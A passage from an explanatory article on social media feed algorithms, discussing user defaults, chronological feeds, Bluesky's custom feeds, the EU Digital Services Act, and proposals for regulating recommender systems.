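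Most people leave settings alone, however. On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. When people had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did, but when hiding was the default, 35 percent left it on. Better design can help. The chronological feed on X had its own tab, and 24 percent of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using it, though about three-quarters still used the feed the company had chosen.

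Giving users control over their feed can also come too late. In the same experiment, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its political effects. Users had followed activist accounts that the algorithm had shown them, and they kept following those accounts in the chronological feed.

Competition between feeds on the same network looks more promising than competition between platforms, which might reward either the platform that treats its users best or the one they find hardest to stop using. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed, so a newspaper could run one for readers who trust its judgement, and they could stay on the same network as their friends. This solves the problem of legitimacy because nobody has to accept an editor they didn't choose, but it would do little for people who never choose a feed.

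Regulators can require platforms to give all users more options. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommenders that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed is an obvious way to comply, but it has drawbacks. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, because the normal feeds had been filtering some of them out.

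Regulation would probably achieve more by requiring platforms to run longer tests, ask users independently chosen questions and publish the answers. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily if the results might embarrass them. These rules would also leave the choice of what to promote with companies and users. A law that specified which posts count as important would give that choice to the government, which many users would trust even less than they trust Facebook's contractors.
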